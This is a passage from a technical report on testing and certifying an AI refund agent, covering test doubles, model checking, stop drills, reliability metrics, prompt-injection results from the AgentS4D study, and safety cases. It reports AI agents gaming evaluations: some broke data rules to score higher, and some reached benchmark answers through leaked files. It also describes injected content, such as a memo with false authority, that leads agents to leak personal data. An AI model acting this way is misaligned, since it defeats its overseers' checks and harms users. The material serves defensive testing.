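Most of these tests use test doubles, stand-ins for real tools, such as a fake payment service that records requests without moving money. A double that behaves better than the real tool can make a broken runtime pass. If the fake service recognises idempotency keys and the real one ignores them, the crash test will show one payment when the real service would make two.

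The difference between a fake tool and the real one can be much less obvious. Khan found that several Python frameworks could cancel a tool that was written to be interruptible while it waits. When the same tool ran on a separate thread, which the framework could not interrupt, its action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. A programmer might well write the fake payment tool the first way and the real one the second way. The stop test would then pass every time, but a stopped agent could still pay a refund.

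The best protection is to run the same tests against the double and the provider's own test system, and to correct the double wherever they differ. Even a provider's test system may be too reliable, so the double should also produce faults on demand. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) lists timeouts, rate limits, truncated replies, and partial writes, where a tool completes some of the work and then returns an error. Its harsh setting makes 10% of calls time out and 5% end in partial writes, and a fixed random seed makes the sequence repeatable. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) adds replies that are wrong but plausible and raise no error. The shop's order lookup could return a correctly formatted record belonging to another customer.

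An unrealistic test double can also stop a test from reaching the code it is meant to check. Xiong and colleagues' generator therefore matches the data, program state and order of calls that the rest of the harness expects. It missed most of the 250 known past bugs but detected 43, while the best general-purpose generator detected two.

### Generating tests from a rule

Property-based testing helps engineers find faults they have not thought to test for. The engineer states a rule, and software generates thousands of random cases that might break it. The shop's rule could be that the payment service never pays for the same order item twice. The software would build sequences from eight events: propose, approve, refuse, stop, crash, restart, lose a reply and deliver a request twice. When a sequence breaks the rule, the software removes events until it has a short sequence that still fails.

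Khan found a serious bug in the new gateway with random sequences like these. If the agent submitted an action that needed approval and then submitted it again marked as not needing approval, the gateway released the action but left the first request waiting. Approving that request later released the action a second time. Each event looks ordinary, and few people would have thought to test them in that order.

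Random testing works well for short sequences. If a bug needs five particular events in order from a fresh start, one random sequence in 8⁵, or 32,768, will trigger it. Running about 98,000 sequences gives a 95% chance of finding it and takes under two minutes at 1,000 a second. For a bug that needs ten particular events, reaching the same chance at the same rate would take about 37 days.

Agents can write such tests too. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an agent that reads a program's documentation, derives rules from it and tests the program against them. The agent then reviews each failure, because the cause may be a wrong rule rather than a bug in the program. For a payment gateway, a person should at least approve the rules.

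### Checking every state

A model checker examines every state that a simplified description of the runtime can reach. "Model" here means that description, not the language model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard notation, M ⊨ φ, meaning that the description M satisfies the property φ. M can represent the language model as a source of arbitrary proposals, so the result does not depend on which language model the agent uses.

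Suppose a run can be running, waiting for approval or stopped, and the runtime also remembers whether an approved payment is ready to go. The property is that no payment happens after the run has stopped. In symbols,

φ = □(stopped → □ ¬pay)

where □ means "at every moment from now on" and ¬ means "not". A programmer's first design might allow these events:

| State | Payment ready? | Possible events |
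|---|---|---|
| Running | No | Propose a refund (go to waiting), or stop |
| Waiting for approval | No | Approve (go to running, payment ready), refuse (go to running), or stop |
| Running | Yes | Pay (go to running, no payment ready), or stop |
| Stopped | No | None |
| Stopped | Yes | Pay |

The checker starts in the first row and follows every event to every new state. It finds that the sequence propose, approve, stop, pay breaks the property. The programmer forgot that a stop order can arrive when a payment is ready. If stopping also cancels the ready payment, the last row becomes unreachable. Only four states remain, and payment is possible in just one of them, where the run has not been stopped. The property therefore holds for event sequences of any length.

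The number of states to check grows quickly with the number of runs and actions. Khan's gateway had 729 states with two runs and two actions, 804,357 with three of each, and almost 75 million with four runs and three actions, which took about 29 minutes to check. *Anumati* (2026), which checks a protocol for consent between agents, notes that a search within such limits is not a proof for larger numbers. Khan therefore also produced a computer-checked proof by induction that covers any number of runs and actions.

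Model checking exposed another bug in the gateway. If somebody rejected an action after the gateway had released it, the gateway recorded it as both released and rejected. An auditor could not have told from that record whether the money had gone out.

### What a proof leaves out

The proof about the shop's run treats a payment as one instantaneous event, but the runtime sends a request and the payment service acts on it later. If the description splits the payment into "send" and "arrive", the checker finds a new violation: propose, approve, send, stop, arrive. The gateway cannot recall a request that has left. The shop must either limit its promise to sending no requests after the stop, or rely on the payment service to reject requests whose credential has expired.

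The property being checked may also be wrong. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) checked approval, quota and audit rules in 4,608 configurations covering 203,712 states, and notes that somebody still has to review whether those rules express the intended policy. If the intended refund limit were $100 and a programmer typed $1,000, the check would still pass as long as no refund above $1,000 went out without approval.

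The code may differ from the description. Khan ran the same 12 million random operations on both and found no difference. This is strong evidence that they match, but only for the kinds of sequences the test generated.

Proofs about a gateway also assume that every action passes through it and that outside systems behave as described. *Secure Formal Raising* (2026) checked more than 72 million transitions for rules such as single-use permits, but used no real login service, language model or network tool. Such a proof would not have revealed the stray token in the PocketOS case. Testers have to check these assumptions by injecting faults into real systems.

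### What a runtime can certify

Sometimes a runtime cannot give a guarantee even though its code has no bugs. *AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) works out mathematically when this happens. In plain terms, a runtime can certify only differences it can observe, and can enforce only interventions it has the authority to make.

Suppose the shop is moving from payment provider A to provider B, and each refund must go through the right one. The runtime can send a refund to A, send it to B or hold it. If it cannot tell which provider is right, it faces the same problem as with a lost reply, and needs an action that is safe in both cases:

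{send to A, hold} ∩ {send to B, hold} = {hold}

Holding the refund is safe, but the customer never gets the money. More generally, let y be what the runtime observes, a the model's proposal, and S(x, a) the actions that are both possible and safe in situation x. A runtime that decides from y and a alone can stay safe if and only if, for every y and a that can occur,

⋂ S(x, a) ≠ ∅

where the intersection covers every situation x that fits y and a.

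The proposal can supply the missing information. If provider A's order numbers have five digits and provider B's have seven, the order number in the proposed refund shows where to send it. Zhong and Zhu's second theorem is that observing the proposal never makes safe control harder. It makes safe control possible where it wasn't before when it divides situations that share no safe action into groups whose members do share one.

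Their first theorem concerns the risk of simplifying an agent's description before certifying it. A certifier might list five-digit and seven-digit numbers as possible proposals but drop the link between number and provider. The list of proposals is complete, but the certifier now has to allow for combinations that never occur, and holding is again the only action that is safe in all of them. In an example that Zhong and Zhu construct without a hold option, the certifier can certify nothing from the simplified description, although the full description shows that the system can stay safe.

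The third theorem distinguishes staying safe indefinitely from reaching a confirmed goal within a fixed number of steps. Zhong and Zhu illustrated the difference with tasks in which a runtime had to send updates to the correct one of two systems. They ran 450 trials of each of four versions, and the model's proposals stayed within the rules in 428 of them.

| Version of the runtime | Unsafe actions | Tasks finished | Tasks confirmed as finished |
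|---|---|---|---|
| Full information and authority | 0 | 428 | 428 |
| Cannot see which system is right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can send to only one system | 0 | 410 | 410 |
| Cannot check whether an update took effect | 0 | 410 | None |

These numbers mostly follow from the design, since Zhong and Zhu programmed the second version to hold in every uncertain case. The last row shows what would happen at a shop whose payment provider offered no way to look up a refund. Eighteen tasks remained unfinished, and the runtime could not identify them.

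Zhong and Zhu also calculate how much protection a certificate gives if its assumptions sometimes fail. As with the limit on payment attempts, adding the chances for each turn gives an upper limit for the whole run. If the chance that an assumption fails is at most one in a million per turn, a run of 30 turns has at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of leaving the safe region. At 10,000 runs a day, the certificate could fail in up to 110 runs a year. Not all of these failures would lead to a wrong payment, but the shop's budget allows only one large unapproved refund a year.

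### Timed stop drills

OpenAI's automatic stop failed during a real incident, and the best way to find such a fault earlier is to run drills. A team can make these drills as severe as it likes in staging, the test copy of the system.

1. The tester starts several runs with sub-agents, driven by a script that ignores requests to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) issues its halt after the first or second command, so that the agent always has work left to do. That experiment measures whether a model obeys a written halt, whereas the shop's drill has to work even if the model refuses.
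2. An operator orders the stop, and the clock starts. Over repeated drills, the order should arrive during a model call, during a payment, while a run waits for approval and while a sub-agent is working.
3. The tester notes when the last request reached the payment service and when the last process ended.
4. The operator restarts the system, and the tester checks that no refund has gone missing or gone out twice.

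Sub-agents deserve particular attention because frameworks differ in what "cancel" does. *Airlock* (2026) compares several. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message keep running after a cancellation. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, cancels one task at a time, and success "is not guaranteed" according to its specification. Joshi's (2026) own harness had a related problem, reported in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*. It passed a scripted test of the basic rule that no new tool call starts after a stop, but failed the broader checklist item on stopping.

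Staging tests cannot confirm that the live credentials expire or that the employee on call answers at 3 a.m., so the shop also needs drills in production. It can begin with a test customer whose refunds go to the shop's own account, and later stop every run at a quiet hour. Timing should start at a simulated alert, not at the stop order, so that it includes the employee's reaction time. At the average rate, five minutes of downtime would delay about 35 complaints, which is a small delay to accept for finding a broken stop mechanism.

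The shop should judge drills by the slowest result. If the limit is 35 seconds, a stop that takes 40 is a failure, even if the average is well under the limit. The shop also needs many drills to show that failures are rare. After twelve successful monthly drills in production, the failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Three hundred successful automated drills in staging would lower that upper bound to 1%, but only for faults that staging and production share.

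## Measuring how often the whole agent fails

Tests with a scripted model can show that the gateway refuses a $1,500 refund, but not how often the refund agent misreads a complaint, applies the wrong policy or refunds the wrong order. Those errors come from the model and the runtime together, so the shop has to run the complete agent on realistic complaints and count the failures. It also has to test each complaint more than once, because the agent may handle it correctly the first time and wrongly the second.

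### How much identical runs differ

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, reports an extreme example of how much scores can vary between runs. On one expense-reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 on its first two runs and 0.70 on its third, so running each model only once could have put either one ahead.

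Averages over many tasks vary less, but they still differ from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. An agent's average score changed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run of each task they used, and setting the model's temperature to zero did not remove the variation. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

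A company that compares vendors on a few demonstrations may choose the weaker one. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave six combinations of agent software and model the same task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each combination 52 times. The typical variation between runs of one combination (0.0107 on their accuracy measure) was larger than the spread between the six averages (0.0095). Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the combinations apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

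### Success at least once and success every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because a customer-service agent has to be right consistently. If c of n recorded runs of a task succeeded, the estimates for that task are

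pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The tester then averages over all tasks. Suppose the refund agent resolves the complaint about the cracked kettle in four of five runs. There are ten possible pairs of runs. Six pairs contain two successes, and all ten contain at least one, so pass^2 is 60% and pass@2 is 100%.

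Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on these measures.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Succeeds 90% of the time on every complaint | Always succeeds on 90% of complaints, never on the rest |
| One attempt | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

Agent Y is easier to manage than agent X. If Y's failures all involve gift cards, the shop can send gift-card complaints to employees, but nobody can predict which complaint X will get wrong.

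Pass@k suits work that somebody can check before using it, such as code with good tests, where a programmer can keep the best of eight attempts. It doesn't suit the shop's refunds, because the shop can't issue a refund eight times and keep the best attempt. Pass^k doesn't measure what the shop's customers experience either, since the agent normally runs once per complaint. The shop can mainly use it to see whether failures are concentrated in a few tasks or spread across many. Pass^k also falls as k rises for any agent that succeeds only sometimes on the same task, so a pass^20 of 50% can be a better result than a pass^3 of 60%.

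*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that in 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in one attempt, but on only 25% in all eight of eight attempts. Newer models do better on harder tests, but the gap remains. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, including refunds, bookings and insurance claims. They ran every task 20 times from the same starting data. Software then checked the final state of the databases, and a run failed if a required change was missing or the agent had made an extra one.

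Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of tasks. If it had had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would have passed all 20 attempts on only about 0.03% of them. Its failures are therefore concentrated in the other half of the tasks, where it succeeded about 36% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B looks moderately worse on single attempts, at 51.7%, but it passed all 20 attempts on only 10.9% of tasks. It solved 89.4% at least once, so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 78% of tasks, which would make its failures hard for a shop to work around.

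Repeated failures can be harmful. On one group of 18 analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents got no task right three times in a row, and the best agent got two tasks right three times in a row. The only sensible option is to send such tasks elsewhere, which works only if the operator has noticed the pattern.

### The Princeton study

The most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from average success is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers used two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. The second has 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, involving refunds, booking changes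 and cancellations.

The researchers ran each task five times, with the model's randomness set to zero where the provider allowed it. They also ran five paraphrases of each task, injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and parameter names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records for broken rules. The researchers used these results to calculate twelve metrics in four dimensions.

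| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | A task succeeds every time or fails every time |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Runs of a task use the same kinds of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Runs of a task take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Runs of a task cost about the same in money and time |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail |
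| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy holds up when the user rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Tasks with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Successes get higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and outcome is small |
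| Safety | Compliance | Few runs break a rule |
| Safety | Harm | The violations that do occur are mild |

Outcome consistency has a simple formula. If p̂ₜ is the share of successful runs on task t and there are T tasks, then

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

Suppose the refund agent succeeds in five of five runs on one complaint, four of five on a second and none of five on a third. The scores are 1, 0.36 and 1, which average 0.79. The third complaint scores 1 because its outcome never varies, so the score should be reported with the success rate, which here is 60%. Five runs also make an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2, because chance rarely produces an even split and five runs cannot produce one.

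The main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over about two years. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled faults and changed formats well, but paraphrasing still caused trouble for some. Newer models broke fewer rules. Incorrect charges or refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, and the refund agent's only job is to handle refunds.

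A shop that uses confidence scores to decide which cases to escalate needs scores that tend to be lower when the agent fails. Calibration improved in newer models, but on τ-bench most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An agent that gives every refund 80% confidence and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help the runtime decide which refunds to escalate.

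The good result for faults is weaker than the 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about a tenth of the injected faults survive these retries, so roughly 2% of calls return an error to the agent. When a fault does survive, the tool never ran, so the test leaves out the most dangerous case for a payment, in which the money is sent but the reply is lost.

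The study's overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers treat safety as a separate hard limit because an average would hide rare severe violations. The safety score can still hide them, because it is also an average, equal to 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its mean severity. A count of severe violations is safer than any score, because an agent that commits the worst kind of violation in 1% of runs would score 0.99 and, at the shop's volume, commit 100 of them a day.

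The study also recommends stricter requirements for agents that act without human approval. When a person approves each output, an inconsistent suggestion is mostly an annoyance, but an unattended agent's output takes effect without review. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. The principle is sound, but human review justifies a lower requirement only to the extent that reviewers catch errors. In Anthropic's test, people refused fewer than one in seven planted dangerous commands.

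The researchers list several limits. They tested each benchmark with a single runtime, so they can't tell how much a different runtime would have changed the results. Two benchmarks cover few of the tasks that agents do, a language model judged safety, and the choice and weighting of metrics are partly subjective. The scale also affects how small the improvement looks. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, the least accurate agent (16.7% accuracy) has a reliability score of 0.69, and the highest reliability score is 0.87. An inaccurate agent can get a fairly high score because the scale counts consistent failure as consistency and measures robustness only against the agent's own normal accuracy.

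In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, so it doesn't show whether the newest models are more reliable. The dashboard describes a correction to the outcome-consistency score. The preprint's formula gave zero to every task whose runs did not all have the same outcome, so scores from before the correction are not comparable with current ones. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, which shows how much the tasks matter.

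### Whether the runtime changes the failure rate

A test has to combine several runtimes with several models to separate the runtime's effect from the model's. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) did this with four harnesses and five models. It built 328 cases from 76 office tasks, each with malicious content in one place, such as an uploaded file, a web page, the agent's memory or an add-on skill. In one case, a memo with false claims of authority encourages the agent to put protected personal data in a staff manual. Each of the 20 combinations ran every case once, for 6,560 runs. Software checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it did something unsafe.

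Agents did something unsafe in 68.0% of runs. They finished the task in 97% of those unsafe runs, so checking only for task completion would have missed nearly all of them.

The next table gives the share of runs that were unsafe. It excludes runs with no clear verdict, as well as safe runs with no evidence that the agent encountered or defended against the malicious content.

| Model | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
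|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 90.7% | 91.2% | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.0% | 82.7% | 84.2% | 93.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 64.7% | 61.4% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 58.1% | 58.0% | 60.8% | 63.9% |

The model mattered more than the harness. Averages ranged from 60% to 91% across models but only from 73% to 79% across the four harnesses, whose uncertainty intervals overlap. Changing the harness made almost no difference for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but it made a 10- or 11-point difference for DeepSeek and MiniMax. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance because each combination of model and harness ran each case only once.

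Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that switching from one general-purpose harness to another is a poor way to make an agent safe. They also support testing the exact combination that will go into production. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend this on other grounds. When they moved three agents to a larger model, one gained more than twice as much as the others. Zhou and colleagues' results don't rule out preventing unsafe actions in the runtime, because the harnesses had no added defences and software handled their permission prompts. In some cases an attempt counted as unsafe even if something blocked it, so a gateway that stopped the action would not have improved the result.

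### Unrepresentative tasks and faulty graders

The 68% rate in AgentS4D does not predict how often the refund agent will misbehave, because every case contains an attack. The rate also depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Hiding an instruction in ordinary material led to unsafe behaviour in 99% of the counted runs when the material was an add-on skill, but in 47% when it came from an outside tool service.

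If a shop knows its own mix of complaints, it can correct for a different mix in the test. Suppose the agent fails on 1% of simple complaints and 20% of disputed ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 10.5%, but if only 5% of real complaints are disputed, the rate in operation is about 2%. The shop can't correct for a type of complaint that the test leaves out. For instance, the simulated customers in the tests by Li and colleagues are cooperative and keep the same goal, while real customers may lie or change their minds. Conditions also change over time. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored their agents' programs on flights from a later year, only a third of the improvement remained.

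The grader can also be wrong. The Princeton study uses only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 had faults. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the reduced set, some answer keys required cancellations that the airline's policy forbade, and some tasks asked for bookings on dates that had already passed, so an agent that correctly refused would have failed. Faults can also inflate an agent's score. The Princeton team found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file in their working directory or through copies online, and blocked both routes. In December 2025, Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test.

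Grading errors distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 test runs contain a severe failure, and the grader catches 80% of severe failures but also flags 1% of good runs. It will flag 8 real failures and about 100 good runs. The team needs a person to read every flagged run, and a sample of the others to estimate how many failures the grader misses.

High scores can be a sign that an agent broke the rules. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the rules about which data the program could use. Similarly, a shop that judges agents only by how many complaints they close might favour one that pays every refund customers ask for.

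### How many clean runs a claim needs

If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after a test with no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below a target r, we therefore need about 3/r runs without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs without a failure |
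|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,825 (the refund gateway's limit) | About 5,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |

To check that the gateway meets the limit it set earlier when it divided its failure budget, the shop must test the gateway on about 5,500 wrong payment proposals, and the gateway must block them all. If the shop is willing to accept one miss, it needs about 8,700 proposals, and it must choose between the two tests before it starts. A tester who keeps going after each miss until the figures look good will eventually approve some bad gateways. Even a gateway that misses only 1 in 10,000 wrong proposals, a fifth of the allowed rate, has a 42% chance of failing the 5,500-proposal test.

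Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A gateway gives the same answer whenever it receives the same proposal in the same circumstances, so running 100 different proposals 55 times each counts as 100 tests, not 5,500. The shop learns more from repeating tasks when it tests the model, because the model's output varies, but it would learn still more from new tasks. The Princeton study ran 26 airline tasks five times each, for a total of 130 runs. Even if none contained a severe violation, the upper bound on the rate of severe violations would be 2.3% at best.

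Realistic wrong proposals are hard to collect because the model proposes a wrong large payment in only 1 run of 2,000. Collecting 5,500 natural examples would take 11 million runs, the same number the shop would need to test the complete agent directly. Testing the gateway separately saves effort only if engineers create the wrong proposals, by writing scripts or by giving the model misleading complaints. The result then holds for the engineers' proposals, but the gateway may miss a larger share of the errors the model makes on its own.

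### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that statistical testing can't establish the reliability needed for life-critical software. Aviation, for example, expects no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show this, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

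Butler and Finelli also examined two methods that might reduce the testing needed. The first is to record how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs and then extrapolate. They found that this still requires far too much testing when the target rate is very low. The second is to run several separately written programs and take the majority output. Three programs that each fail rarely would almost never fail together if their failures were independent, but showing independence at such low rates takes as much testing as showing the low failure rate directly.

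Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with Bayesian statistics, which describe how evidence should change a belief. If a tester initially considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely and then sees n clean runs, the chance that the next m runs are also clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 without one is only about 50%. A tester who starts out more confident in the agent will reach a more favourable conclusion, but much of the confidence in that conclusion will come from the starting opinion, not from the test.

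One part of this argument is weaker for agents, because a test run takes minutes and thousands can run at the same time. If a run costs 10 cents, the shop could buy 11 million of them for $1.1 million. But it would not have 11 million realistic customers to test with, so most of the runs would use simulated complaints that share the simulator's blind spots. The result of a larger test therefore depends more on how realistic the simulation is.

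### Smaller claims, separate layers and staged release

The shop can best answer Butler and Finelli by showing that the agent's mistakes have limited effects, so that it doesn't need to show that serious mistakes almost never happen. For example, a counter in the runtime can enforce a daily limit of $5,000 on all refunds. Engineers can check the counter directly, and the limit holds however often the model is wrong. Testing then has to support only claims about moderate error rates, such as the share of small refunds that go to the wrong customer.

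Separate layers of protection also reduce the testing needed, if they fail independently. Suppose the payment provider stops nine in ten unapproved large refunds. The gateway's failure limit then loosens to about 1 in 180, which takes about 550 proposals to show. Showing the provider's rate takes another 29, whereas the gateway alone would need 5,500. Butler and Finelli attacked the assumption of independence, though removing shared causes of failure makes it more plausible. Testing both layers together to rule out a joint failure rate of 1 in 1,825 would still take 5,500 proposals.

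A third reply is to release the agent in stages, using the results of each stage to limit the harm the next could do. After n clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. At that rate, a following stage of m runs would have 3m/n failures. The shop could plan its stages as follows for a failure such as sending one customer's details to another.

| Stage | Runs | Total so far | Highest plausible rate if all are clean | Failures that rate would cause next |
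|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts, employees act | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 |
| 1% of complaints for 60 days | 6,000 | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 10 |
| 10% of complaints for 30 days | 30,000 | 39,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 69 |
| All complaints for 90 days | 900,000 | 939,000 | 1 in 313,000 | 12 in the following year |

The jump to all complaints is too large because it could expose 69 customers before the 90 days are over. The shop could add a stage or stop at the first failure, but stopping works only if the shop notices the failure. It should therefore check messages and payments against independent records from the first day, instead of waiting for customers to complain.

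The first stage's results are also weaker evidence than they appear. When an employee answers the customer, the customer responds to the employee's message, so nobody finds out how the agent would have handled a response to its own. Adding these runs to the later totals assumes that the agent behaves the same way in both settings.

Once the agent handles all complaints, its ordinary operation, at 3.65 million runs a year, provides the evidence. One year without a failure shows that the failure rate is below about three a year, and three years without one show that it is below one a year. In general, to show from experience alone that a failure happens less than once in some period, a company has to go three such periods without seeing it.

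### When the model changes

Few shops will run the same model for three years. A new model can have a different failure rate, so clean runs with the old one are only indirect evidence about the new one, and any certificate should apply only to a particular version. The shop may not know when a model has changed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka pinned their model names and agent versions, but the companies hosting the models could still alter the software behind those names at any time.

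The shop should keep a fixed set of complaints and run it after every announced change and at regular intervals between changes. The set has to be large, because an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the failure rate from 1% to 2% requires about 2,300 independent runs of each version. Severe failures are usually too rare to compare this way, so after a major update the shop should go back to an earlier stage of release, with fewer complaints and lower limits.

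Updating the model can also undermine evidence about a gateway whose code has not changed, because the new model may make different wrong proposals. If the old model never proposed refunds in Swiss francs, a bug in the currency check could have gone unnoticed for years. A proof that covers every currency and amount would still hold, but testers would need to replace the 5,500 test proposals with errors typical of the new model.

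## Standards, law and certification

Evidence about the refund agent can go out of date as soon as the shop changes the model, so anyone relying on it needs to know which version it describes. Customers, insurers and regulators can't inspect the gateway or repeat the shop's tests, so they may ask for a certificate, which is a signed statement that particular claims are true of a particular agent.

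### What a certificate has to state

A certificate that only calls the refund agent "reliable" is useless, because no test result could contradict it. A certificate needs at least these entries to be useful.

| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model and runtime | Model build 6.2-1104, configuration 37, gateway rules 14 |
| Tools and permissions | Four tools, and a payment credential that can only refund existing orders |
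| Claims | For example, at most one refund above $100 a year without an employee's approval, at up to 10,000 runs a day |
| Evidence | The tests, proofs and records behind each claim, with dates |
| Checker | Who ran the tests, who paid for them, and what they left out |
| Expiry | An end date, and the changes that void the certificate sooner |

Permissions belong on the list because the damage that code can do depends on the credentials it runs with. If the token that the PocketOS agent found had worked only in the test environment, the live database would have survived.

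The United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* recommends evaluating the model and harness as a pair, since the harness can make a strong model do badly or a modest one do well. It says a description of the harness should cover, among other things, the tools, the actions that need approval, and how the runtime condenses earlier text. The last item is easy to forget, but it mattered when OpenClaw condensed its context and lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait.

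### The safety case

Test results need an explanation of why they support a claim. A safety case provides this explanation as a structured argument that breaks the main claim into smaller ones and ties each to evidence. Britain required safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

For the refund agent, the main claim could be that it issues at most one large refund a year without approval. This claim needs five supporting claims.

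| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly proposes a large refund in at most 1 run in 2,000 | 260 such proposals in 600,000 logged runs | A new model, or a fraudster who finds a message that works |
| The gateway misses at most 1 in 1,825 of these proposals | 5,500 varied wrong proposals, all refused, and a check of every state | A kind of proposal that neither covers |
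| Every payment goes through the gateway | A search for stray credentials, and a daily match between payments and log entries | A token in a file nobody searched |
| Only employees can create approvals | Failed attempts to write to the approval database with the agent's credentials | A shared employee password |
| The shop runs the code it tested | A hash of the code and settings, compared at every start | An urgent fix that skips the comparison |

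The number follows from the first two claims by the same calculation as the shop's failure budget. The other three claims rule out ways of bypassing that calculation, such as forging an approval.

Laying the argument out like this shows that it is weakest under deliberate attack, when nearly every run could produce a bad proposal and the first claim fails. The shop then has to rely on the check of every state, whose result does not depend on how often the model errs. If the shop has only the 5,500 test proposals, it should limit the certificate to ordinary traffic.

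The argument as a whole is also less certain than each claim that supports it. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of five claims, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%, because the chances of error can add up. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the reviewer may need to be 99% sure of each claim.

### Agent Reliability Profiles

Hsu and colleagues worked with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, to write a detailed proposal for certifying agents in banks and other financial companies using a document called an Agent Reliability Profile. They did so partly because US bank regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk in April 2026, which left banks without a shared way to describe an agent to an examiner. The proposal is a working draft from September 2026, and the next step is to compile profiles for real deployments.

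A profile covers one deployment, D, and not a vendor's product. Its scope is

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

and the whole profile is

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}.

For the refund agent, the symbols might stand for the following.

| Symbol | Meaning | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| T | Autonomy tier | T3: handles the whole complaint, but passes large refunds to an employee |
| O | Operating domain | Complaints about the shop's own orders, in dollars |
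| A⁺ | Permitted actions | Look up orders and policy, write to the customer, pay refunds |
| A⁻ | Prohibited actions | Issue store credit, change permissions, create sub-agents |
| C | Control envelope, the layers of containment | Gateway, $100 limit, daily cap, 30-turn limit, audit log |
| E | Evidence and where it came from | Test results, settings, signed documents |
| F | Floors, which the agent must pass | No unapproved large refund in any test |
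| V | Validity | One month, or until a listed change |
| I | Identity | The owner, issuer, method and signatures |

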